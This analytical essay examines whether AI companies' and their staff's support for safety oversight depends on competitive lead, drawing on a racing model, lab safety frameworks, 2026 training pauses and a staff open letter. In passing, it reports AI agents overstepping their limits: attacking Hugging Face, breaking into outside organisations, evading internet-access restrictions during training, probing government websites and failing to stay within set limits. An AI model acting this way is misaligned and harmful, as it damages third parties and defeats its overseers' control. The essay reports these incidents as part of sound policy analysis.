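Companies and investors have since made the argument about China in debates over AI safety. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC that raised more than $100 million and promised to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI Action Plan, using it to support every policy proposal, from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules. Citing China in support of every proposal does little to show which ones would help the United States compete.

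Transformer accepts that some people who make the argument believe it. It also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has its own interest in how Washington sees the race.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, disputes on its merits the argument that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri calls this belief "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead would last, regulation would slow companies considerably, and the extra speed would make the country safer overall. He disputes all three assumptions. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That figure predates the most recent models, and a short lead can also be used to argue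 against slow licensing.

Other critics rely partly on the American lead. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, from the early debate over GPT-4, argued that the lead was large enough for the United States to introduce safeguards even if they slowed innovation. That argument would weaken if China caught up, whereas Abiri's would still hold because he thinks neither country can keep an advantage for long. People who reject the companies' argument can therefore still disagree about whether a country that has fallen behind is in a position to impose oversight.

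The companies answer that they are concerned about badly designed rules. In his August 2025 letter, Lehane wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors. He compared this to regulating California's aerospace industry so heavily during the space race that it could not innovate. The concern is reasonable when state laws contradict one another, but it is not a reason to oppose a single national audit requirement. It has also become less pressing as states have copied each other's laws. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois law as similar in scope to those in California and New York.

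In September 2026, Lehane argued for regulation on the grounds that America's lead in AI would matter little if people did not trust the technology enough to use it. He wanted the rules to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not to start-ups, so that they would not protect established companies from competition. This argument could be both sincere and commercially convenient. Salop and Scheffman showed that a costly rule can also leave customers better off if it increases demand for the product. An audit that made AI safer and more trusted might do that, even if OpenAI supported it to increase sales.

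In the dispute over chip exports to China, Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to American leadership, but each supports the policy that would help its own business. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers that need advanced chips, wants tighter export controls to stop China from overtaking the United States. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Because each company's position matches its commercial interests, their statements cannot show whether either would hold the same view in the other's business.

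## Company promises that depend on the lead, and the pauses of 2026

Several AI developers have published promises about how they will handle their own dangerous models, and some of these promises mention competitors. Those that do are more useful than lobbying positions for studying conditional support, because a company that lobbies for a rule seldom says what would change its mind. Some of the same companies also paused or delayed work in 2026, so their conduct can be compared with their promises.

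### Why a lead might pay for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of the idea that a lead lets a developer be careful. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

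Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If every team knows every other team's capability, the result is:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

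The lead here is the gap in capability between the top two teams. If this gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

The leader goes no higher because the follower would then have reason to overtake it. When the leader's safety is 0.4, the follower can win only by cutting its own below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower has no reason to cut corners. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, more than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it would get by losing, so it would overtake the leader.

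| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In this model, a leader's caution depends on the size of its lead, and a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. Knowing more about rivals can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance rises to about 67% if every team knows all capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. With five teams that all have this knowledge, the chance is about 83%.

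The model has no regulator, but suppose an outside body could force both teams in the first example to adopt complete safety. The leader would still win the race, but both teams' expected payoffs would rise, the leader's from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5, so both should support the rule. The follower would gain nothing only if enmity were 1. A company whose voluntary caution depends on its rank could therefore want binding oversight of everyone, whether it was ahead or behind.

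The model simplifies real competition. It has one race and one prize, and every precaution slows a company down. In practice, an AI company sells a series of products, can copy its rivals, and may lose customers after an accident. Some audits also take little time. The formula is most useful for thinking about measures that cause long delays, such as holding back an AI model for months.

### What Anthropic promises when it leads, and when it does not

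Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with a list of plans the company expects to carry out regardless of what others do and a longer list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company declined to commit to following the recommendations on its own.

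Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Appendix A of the policy contains three promises about competitors, two of which apply only to "highly capable" models. In February, that meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, changed the definition so that a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

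The clause headed "Anthropic in the lead" applies if the company has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead". It therefore depends almost entirely on rank, and it follows the logic of the racing model, since the lead gives the company time to delay.

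Under a separate clause, if every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can argue strongly that the risk is contained, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those competitors' protections and to delay until it does. The promise depends on reciprocity, so it does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that argument.

The last clause concerns individual protections. If a competitor adopts one that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

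| Anthropic's situation once it has a highly capable model | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, while the lead lasts |
| Competitors are close, and all of them can argue strongly for safety | To delay until its protections match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor is close and cannot argue strongly for safety | No promise to delay |

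The last row describes a close race against a reckless competitor, where the racing model predicts the greatest danger. Version 3.4 partly addresses this gap. Anthropic says there that it remains free to hold models back in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but this is not a promise to pause. Anthropic added this statement in April and described that month's changes as mostly clarifications. The wording of the three clauses did not change between February and July.

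Anthropic decides which row applies. In both versions, it admits that it will often lack the information to know and will have to use its "best judgment". A company that is probably ahead but lacks clear evidence of it is not bound by the clause on leading. "Significant lead" also has no numerical definition. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November Amodei described leading American companies as often only a few months apart, so Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the clause seldom applies.

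Anthropic must obtain a public outside review of its risk report if the report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request such reviews and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers give opinions and recommendations, but the policy does not let them order a delay.

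Anthropic also says it would be best for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge their safety arguments, but it reserves the right to relax its own caution when others are not bound. The racing model shows how these two positions can be consistent. Both would also suit a company that wanted credit for requesting rules that might never be adopted.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for, among other things, the loss of its unilateral commitments and its remark, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including delaying the release of the company's powerful Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's second criticism is more relevant to the question of rank. If safety work is possible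 only from first place, a company that falls behind has a reason to hurry, and one that is ahead has a reason to do almost anything to stay there. Amodei takes the milder view that a follower can still set a good example.

### How other developers' frameworks treat competitors

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. The clause depends on what a rival does, not on OpenAI's rank, so OpenAI could use it whether it was ahead or behind.

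Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also had a reciprocity condition, but a looser one. It said that some protections do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It stated no minimum that the company would keep to regardless of what others did.

Meta's framework, also from February 2025, reserved its strictest response, stopping development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic attacks. Meta's model would not meet that test if a competitor's model already offered the same help, so the duty to stop would fall mainly on whichever company reached a dangerous capability first. The framework's promises did not depend on what rivals promised, and Meta framed this clause as a measure of added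 risk, but it is closer to a condition on a company's rank.

| Framework | What depends on competitors | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when leading | Delays until the risk is contained, while the lead lasts | Rank |
| Anthropic, when all close rivals are careful | Delays until it matches them | Reciprocity |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower safeguards after a rival's unsafe release | Reciprocity |
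| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May adopt its protocols only if others do | Reciprocity |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stops only if its model adds a danger not already available | Closer to rank |

Conditions based on how rivals behave are more common in these texts. OpenAI starts with full safeguards and may relax them if a rival misbehaves, while Anthropic's reciprocity clause starts with no promise to delay and adds one if all its close rivals behave well. OpenAI's default is therefore more protective on paper when nobody knows what the rivals are doing.

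### What Amodei offered to do alone

Amodei's September essay divided his plan in a similar way. Anthropic accepted only one step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for others. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

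Infobae calls this a serious measure that no other laboratory had taken, but objects that it lets outsiders check what Anthropic does without slowing anything down. Slowing down always depended on what others did. Amodei said the American government would have to exempt companies from competition law for them to agree on limits, and he compared a global speed limit on self-improving AI to the treaties that capped nuclear missiles.

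The split reflects how much each measure reduces a company's lead. Evaluators take up staff time and expose trade secrets, but they reduce the lead only a little, so a company can accept them without waiting for rivals. Limits on pace reduce it directly. Starting with evaluators is also practical because they supply the verification that any later agreement would need. Amodei called them the key step for making commitments checkable.

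Altman called independent evaluators "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Elon Musk also agreed with the essay, but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would protect the public from misuse, but the company could still use it to build better models, which was the danger that worried Amodei most.

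Mark Zuckerberg was the least persuaded that the industry needed to slow down together. On 15 September he implied that it did not, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On that view, each company should judge its own models, and a rival's behaviour is no reason to wait or to hurry.

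Altman's promise is slight evidence that one company's example can influence another, but it came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI also needed to reassure the public. The promise has also proved hard to keep in full. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, evaluators were at work by the time of Amodei's second essay, but the laboratories were not giving them everything an employee could see, in order to protect their intellectual property.

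### The pauses, their triggers and the companies' rank

In August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The two-week pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and covered models OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The same month, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests.

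OpenAI paused work again in September, this time halting training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its set limits in internal tests.

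On 30 November Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay, and Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that he would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work and held back the general release of some models.

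| Company and action in 2026 | Reason given, or event that preceded it | Public rank |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Attack on Hugging Face | Among the leaders |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August | Break-ins during security tests | Among the leaders |
| Meta delays Muse, by September | Safety and security concerns | Behind |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | Agents evading limits or probing government sites | First on Epoch's index |
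| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Failures in internal tests | First on Epoch's index |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Precaution, with no incident | Among the leaders |

The ranks are approximate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, led a rival index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis by the end of the month. A company also has information the public lacks about how good its unreleased models are.

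Incidents explain the timing of these pauses better than rank does. OpenAI already held the record when it began rolling out Astra on 3 September, and it stopped work on its best models about three weeks later. Its position had not improved in between, but its agents had misbehaved again. Anthropic and OpenAI were close competitors in August, and both paused after their own models broke into other organisations' systems. Meta delayed a model even though the company was behind, which would not be expected if companies paused only when ahead.

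But rank and incidents are hard to separate, because the companies with the most capable models are also the ones whose models can break into systems. A trailing company might have had no pause to announce because its agents were too weak to cause trouble. The list also includes only disclosed pauses, so it omits any company that had an incident and carried on without saying so. Those cases are needed to tell whether a comfortable lead makes a pause more likely.

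A lead may matter more for the length of a delay than for the decision to begin one. Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months, from February to June, when it thought it was several months ahead. In October Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In November, with rivals close, Anthropic announced a six-week delay and called it very substantial. The racing model predicts this pattern, but the pattern rests on two decisions by one company, one about releasing a finished model and the other about starting a new one.

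### Whether anyone can check a pause

Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But Anthropic set the dates and decides when the work is good enough to continue.

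The prospectus also shows that Anthropic chose the delay before its shares began trading on 19 November, and told investors that such measures could cost it money. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day of the essay. Some funds had to buy shares that day because a stock index was adding the company, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay. But the rise and the release of two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November suggest that the pause did Anthropic little harm.

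Anthropic's competitors did not wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents. thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November. Anthropic kept to its delay anyway, so it will accept a six-week delay without reciprocity, which is more than its written policy requires. Amodei turned to Congress for anything longer.

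Amodei's proposals for self-improving AI give a rough measure of that difference. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors, with safety work exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the period. So Anthropic accepts two weeks on its own, and asks for roughly four to six times as long if its American rivals must wait too. No other company conduct comes closer to measuring how much reciprocity matters, but the comparison is inexact, because Anthropic calls its own rule an experiment and the legal one might cover fewer models.

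OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. They said that OpenAI had paused in September at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI, which had recently held the lead, was asking for reciprocity. It argued that common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

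The two companies disagree about who should enforce it. Amodei wants regulators who can block training or release. OpenAI wants agreement among laboratories, but did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Unless those questions are settled, a laboratory that suspects its rivals of cheating is in the same position as before the agreement.

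OpenAI did promise to publish its progress on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and it wants to use the score with other tests to set the thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the score is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify it because it comes from OpenAI's internal code. In the racing model, the leader is less careful when everyone knows how close the race is. Publishing the scores would help only if it led to an agreement, since otherwise companies would mostly learn how little time they could spare.

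### The country's lead behind the company's

Amodei's willingness to slow down also depends on the United States' lead over China. In November he argued that this lead, which he put at six to 12 months, is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, as thezvi summarises his case. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he said authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If China drew level, his argument for precautions would weaken, even if Anthropic's position among its American rivals had not changed.

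thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. A yes would mean that his objection is about reciprocity. If he said no, some other reason would have to carry it, and he has given two, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He has also said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, a promise with no mention of who is ahead.

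## What laboratory staff have signed and said

Amodei can decide when Anthropic slows down, but most people who build AI models have no such power and may not share their employer's view of oversight. The largest public record of their views is the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of competing companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

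*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes a single request, that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers are worried about AI systems that take over AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control them.

The signers ask for tools to slow AI development, not for a slowdown, so someone who thought the pace in July 2026 was fine could still sign. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that the many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter does not mention audits, compute limits or release rules. It says only that society may need time to "strengthen oversight", so a signature is weak evidence that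 someone would accept any particular check on their employer.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi, who supports the letter, says some of this vagueness was deliberate and thinks fewer people would have signed if the letter had described the dangers more plainly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". The vagueness also hides any conditions that signers attach. An engineer who would slow down alone, one who would insist that China slow down too, and one who would agree only while the United States leads could all have signed it.

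### Who signed, and at what rate

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the site from the day of publication, lists 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Almost all came from four American companies. The total later passed 1,300, according to Fortune (2026).

Neither Nolan nor Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, explain how the organisers checked that signers worked where they said they did. The organisers handled at least one name individually. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name but they listed him as "Roon". Colleagues would probably notice a false name on a public list, but outsiders cannot check the anonymous signatures.

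Raw counts favour large companies, so the rates below divide the signatures in akrolsmir's copy by each company's headcount. Andrew Trask looked up the headcounts of three of the companies on LinkedIn on the day the letter appeared, and thezvi reproduces his figures.

| Employer | Signatures at launch | Staff on LinkedIn | Signing rate | Company's public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% | Endorsed the letter |
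| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% | General statement about safety |
| Meta | 62 | No comparable figure | Unknown | Declined to comment |

These rates are rough. The LinkedIn headcounts depend on people keeping their own profiles up to date, and they include sales staff and recruiters, some of whom signed, as well as researchers. Google's headcount appears to cover only its AI division, Google DeepMind, while its signers include people elsewhere in the company, such as a security chief at Google Cloud, so the rate within DeepMind was probably lower than 1.9%. A missing signature also doesn't mean opposition. More than 90% of Anthropic's staff had not signed at launch, and some may not have seen the letter.

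### Why the rates do not measure the effect of rank

Something other than a company's rank in AI must explain much of the difference in signing rates. Anthropic and OpenAI were close competitors, but Anthropic's rate was three times OpenAI's. The gap between them was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 between OpenAI and Google. Being ahead might still make staff more willing to slow down, since the two companies with the highest signing rates were among the leaders in AI.

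Employers' attitudes may have affected who signed. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios. OpenAI's staff could therefore sign without contradicting their employer. Meta declined to comment, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. On the day that Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A Meta engineer's signature may therefore show more conviction than that of an Anthropic engineer, whose chief executive also signed.

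Companies also attract different people. Anthropic has presented itself as concerned with safety since its founding, so it probably hired more people who already wanted the option to slow down. These employees might have signed at the same rate if Anthropic had been in fifth place.

Employees circulated the letter before publication, and non-profits including Encode AI helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. People often hear about a petition from colleagues, so one enthusiastic team can raise a company's count of signatories. thezvi thinks the effort to collect signatures concentrated on senior staff, because far more than 4% of the best-known names signed.

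Another staff letter from 2026 shows how much the cause and the organisers can affect how many people sign from each company. It supported the limits Anthropic had set on military use of its models, in a dispute with the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 from Google and the rest from OpenAI. That is roughly seven Google signers for every one from OpenAI, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* had more signers from OpenAI than from Google. A change in the two companies' rank could not plausibly explain the reversal.

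Fear of reprisal lowers some signature counts more than others. The Hill reports that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that six of them withheld their names. About half of the signers of the military letter also withheld their names, as did 24% of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* at launch. Roughly a third of signers at Google chose anonymity, a higher share than at Anthropic or OpenAI. This would fit people feeling safer when their employer backed the letter, although some may also have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. At Anthropic, staff may even have felt pressure to sign, since colleagues could see whose names were missing.

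The letter provides no evidence on whether national rank affects support for oversight, because nearly all its signers work for American companies and there is no comparable group from a country that is behind.

### What signers wrote about rivals

Seventy of the signers at launch added a public comment, in a personal capacity. The comments are better evidence than the signatures because people could state conditions in their own words. The table sorts them by the following rule, with each comment counted once, in the first group that fits:

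1. It says that slowing down should preserve the American lead.
2. It rules out success without other companies or countries, using words such as "unless", "only" or "no single country". A call for coordination, however urgent, is not enough.
3. It mentions competition between developers or countries, or calls for them to act together, but sets neither condition.
4. It does none of these.

| Group | Comments | Share | Example |
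|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the American lead | 1 | 1% | "the United States should maintain its edge in AI" (Dylan Moore, OpenAI) |
| Others must take part | 4 | 6% | "We can't do this unless everyone does." (Saul Reynolds-Haertle, Anthropic) |
| Mentions rivals or coordination | 36 | 51% | "we need much, much better coordination" (Matthew Rahtz, Google) |
| No stated condition about rivals | 29 | 41% | "Seat belts and speed limits save lives" (Teddy Lee, Anthropic) |

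Another reader might sort some comments differently. About eight, such as one that says only "Let's work together", are close to the line between the two largest groups. The size of the second group depends even more on the sorting rule. Counting everyone who called coordination necessary would add at least seven people to it, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate". Even then, fewer than one comment in five would count as making other people's participation a condition.

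Few signers wrote about the American lead, even though it dominates the political debate. Only three comments mention China, and two of those describe it as a possible partner. In the third, Alex Zhao of OpenAI argues that American laboratories could coordinate fairly easily but that an arms race with China is the greater danger.

Even Moore's position does not clearly depend on who is ahead. He wrote that the United States should avoid slowing down "while competitors continue to advance", and that any slowdown should be enforceable and deny an advantage to countries that stay out. An equal slowdown would satisfy him, since it would keep the United States ahead. He did not say what he would want if the country fell behind, and he might still insist that other countries slow down too.

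Other signers attached a condition to one measure but not another. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to begin with stronger domestic transparency rules on how companies train and use their most advanced models, while building the means for international coordination. Amodei similarly accepted outside evaluators unilaterally but wanted limits on pace to bind everyone. The plainest support for outside oversight among the 70 comments came from Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, who asked for binding regulation of AI development "now" and did not mention competitors.

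The comments do not suggest that people at leading companies think about rivals in a particular way. Competition or coordination comes up in 11 of the 15 comments from OpenAI and 10 of the 22 from Anthropic, the highest and lowest shares among the four large companies, though both companies were near the front. Google (10 of 16) and Meta (8 of 14) fall in between. With so few comments, one or two different writers could change the order.

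Staff who stated no condition in their comments may still have one. One Anthropic employee wrote only "Think of all we love", which someone with any view of China could have written. Those who commented are also only 6% of those who signed, and they knew that employers and journalists could read their words. None of them said how much of a lead they would give up, so the comments don't show whether their support depends on how much of it they would lose.

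Critics of the letter doubted that signers would give anything up. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies that "They could just stop", according to The Next Web. That is a reasonable challenge to a chief executive, but a company carries on when one engineer stops working. An engineer can resign, as Jacob Coxon did. He signed while working at Anthropic and announced in September that he was leaving, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A resignation is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature because the person gives up a salary, but few people resign, and those who do may be unusual.

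### What earlier surveys asked

A survey avoids some of the problems of a petition, because researchers choose whom to ask and people can disagree in private. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Most wanted the field to prioritise AI safety research more, and a majority thought machine-learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. They trusted international and scientific organisations more than most companies, and had little trust in Chinese technology companies.

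Zhang and colleagues did not ask whether respondents' support for oversight depended on what rivals did or on who was ahead, though low trust in Chinese companies could lead someone to demand verification. The survey also predates the current race, and most of its respondents did not work at the companies now leading it.

In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked more directly about audits when it surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 possible safety practices. Nearly all (98%) agreed that developers of the most advanced AI should commission third-party audits of their models. On average, experts from the companies agreed with the practices slightly more than the other experts did.

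However, each statement was about what "AGI labs should" do (AGI means artificial general intelligence). An expert who wanted audits only if every developer had to accept them could readily agree, since the statement seemed to cover everyone. The survey covered some dealings between companies, such as letting one laboratory scrutinise another, but not their rank or what a company should do if it acted alone. Its 51 respondents were also hand-picked, so the 98% is not an estimate for laboratory staff in general.

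In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI, according to Fortune. A researcher who believes this might want a slowdown regardless of the consequences, or might want the most careful company to win the race, so we can't tell from these beliefs how support for oversight depends on rivals.

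No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a representative sample of laboratory employees about audits, compute limits or release rules, so the best evidence on staff opinion still comes from people who chose to sign something.

### How to find the conditions that a petition hides

The simplest improvement would be an anonymous survey by a university or another body independent of the employers. It could invite a random sample of staff at each company and ask about each measure separately. For example, it could ask whether employees would support audits if only their own company had to accept them, if all American companies did, and if Chinese companies did too. Someone who answered no, yes and yes would want her employer's domestic rivals to be audited too but would not insist on audits of Chinese companies. The survey should also ask about the employer's rank and the country's rank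 separately, because they can affect the same engineer's support in opposite ways.

Some employees would not trust a promise of anonymity, especially on small teams where a job title and a start date identify them. A list experiment protects them better, because researchers ask each person how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Researchers could divide staff at random into three groups. The first would see four harmless statements. The second would see the same four plus "I would support compulsory audits if my company were ahead of its rivals". The third would see the same five statements as the second, but with "behind" instead of "ahead".

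If the three groups agree with 1.8, 2.5 and 2.3 statements on average, the estimates are:

support when ahead = 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7, or 70%

support when behind = 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5, or 50%

The rank effect is 20 percentage points. An employer could tell how a person answered only if that person agreed with every statement or with none, so good designs use harmless statements that few people would accept or reject as a full set.

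A list experiment protects privacy but gives less precise results. With 500 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error on the rank effect would be about 12 points, compared with about six for asking two groups of the same size directly. The experiment could therefore miss a real effect of 10 points, and it would need 1,500 participants, more than signed the letter. It makes sense only if fear would distort direct answers by more than the list method's added imprecision.

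Both kinds of survey collect opinions that cost nothing. A threshold pledge asks for a commitment. Each person promises to act if enough others do, and states how many is enough. Consider 100 invented employees deciding whether to stop working on more capable models:

| Employees | Share of colleagues who must also stop |
|---|---|
| 9 | None |
| 20 | 10% |
| 30 | 30% |
| 41 | 80% |

The same opinions can lead nine people to stop or all 100, depending on whether anyone has to go first. If they decide one after another in public, the first nine stop and nobody follows, because the next 20 are waiting for 10% to stop. If everyone instead submits a threshold in confidence and the organiser looks for the largest group whose conditions all hold, all 100 stop together, which is enough even for the 41 who asked for 80%.

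Some staff letters already serve part of this purpose, because they let people learn what employees of rival companies think, though not whether those employees will act on it. In the military letter, staff accused officials of dividing companies "with fear that the other will give in", a strategy that works only if staff do not know where others stand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* for a similar reason, to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

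*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, suggests that researchers pledge to stop capability work for some months if enough of their peers at all the leading laboratories do the same. They could take leave, refuse to come to work, or work only on safety. They would sign with their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would publish the names only if enough people had signed for the pledge to take effect. Until then, the website would show how many people had pledged at each company without naming the company.

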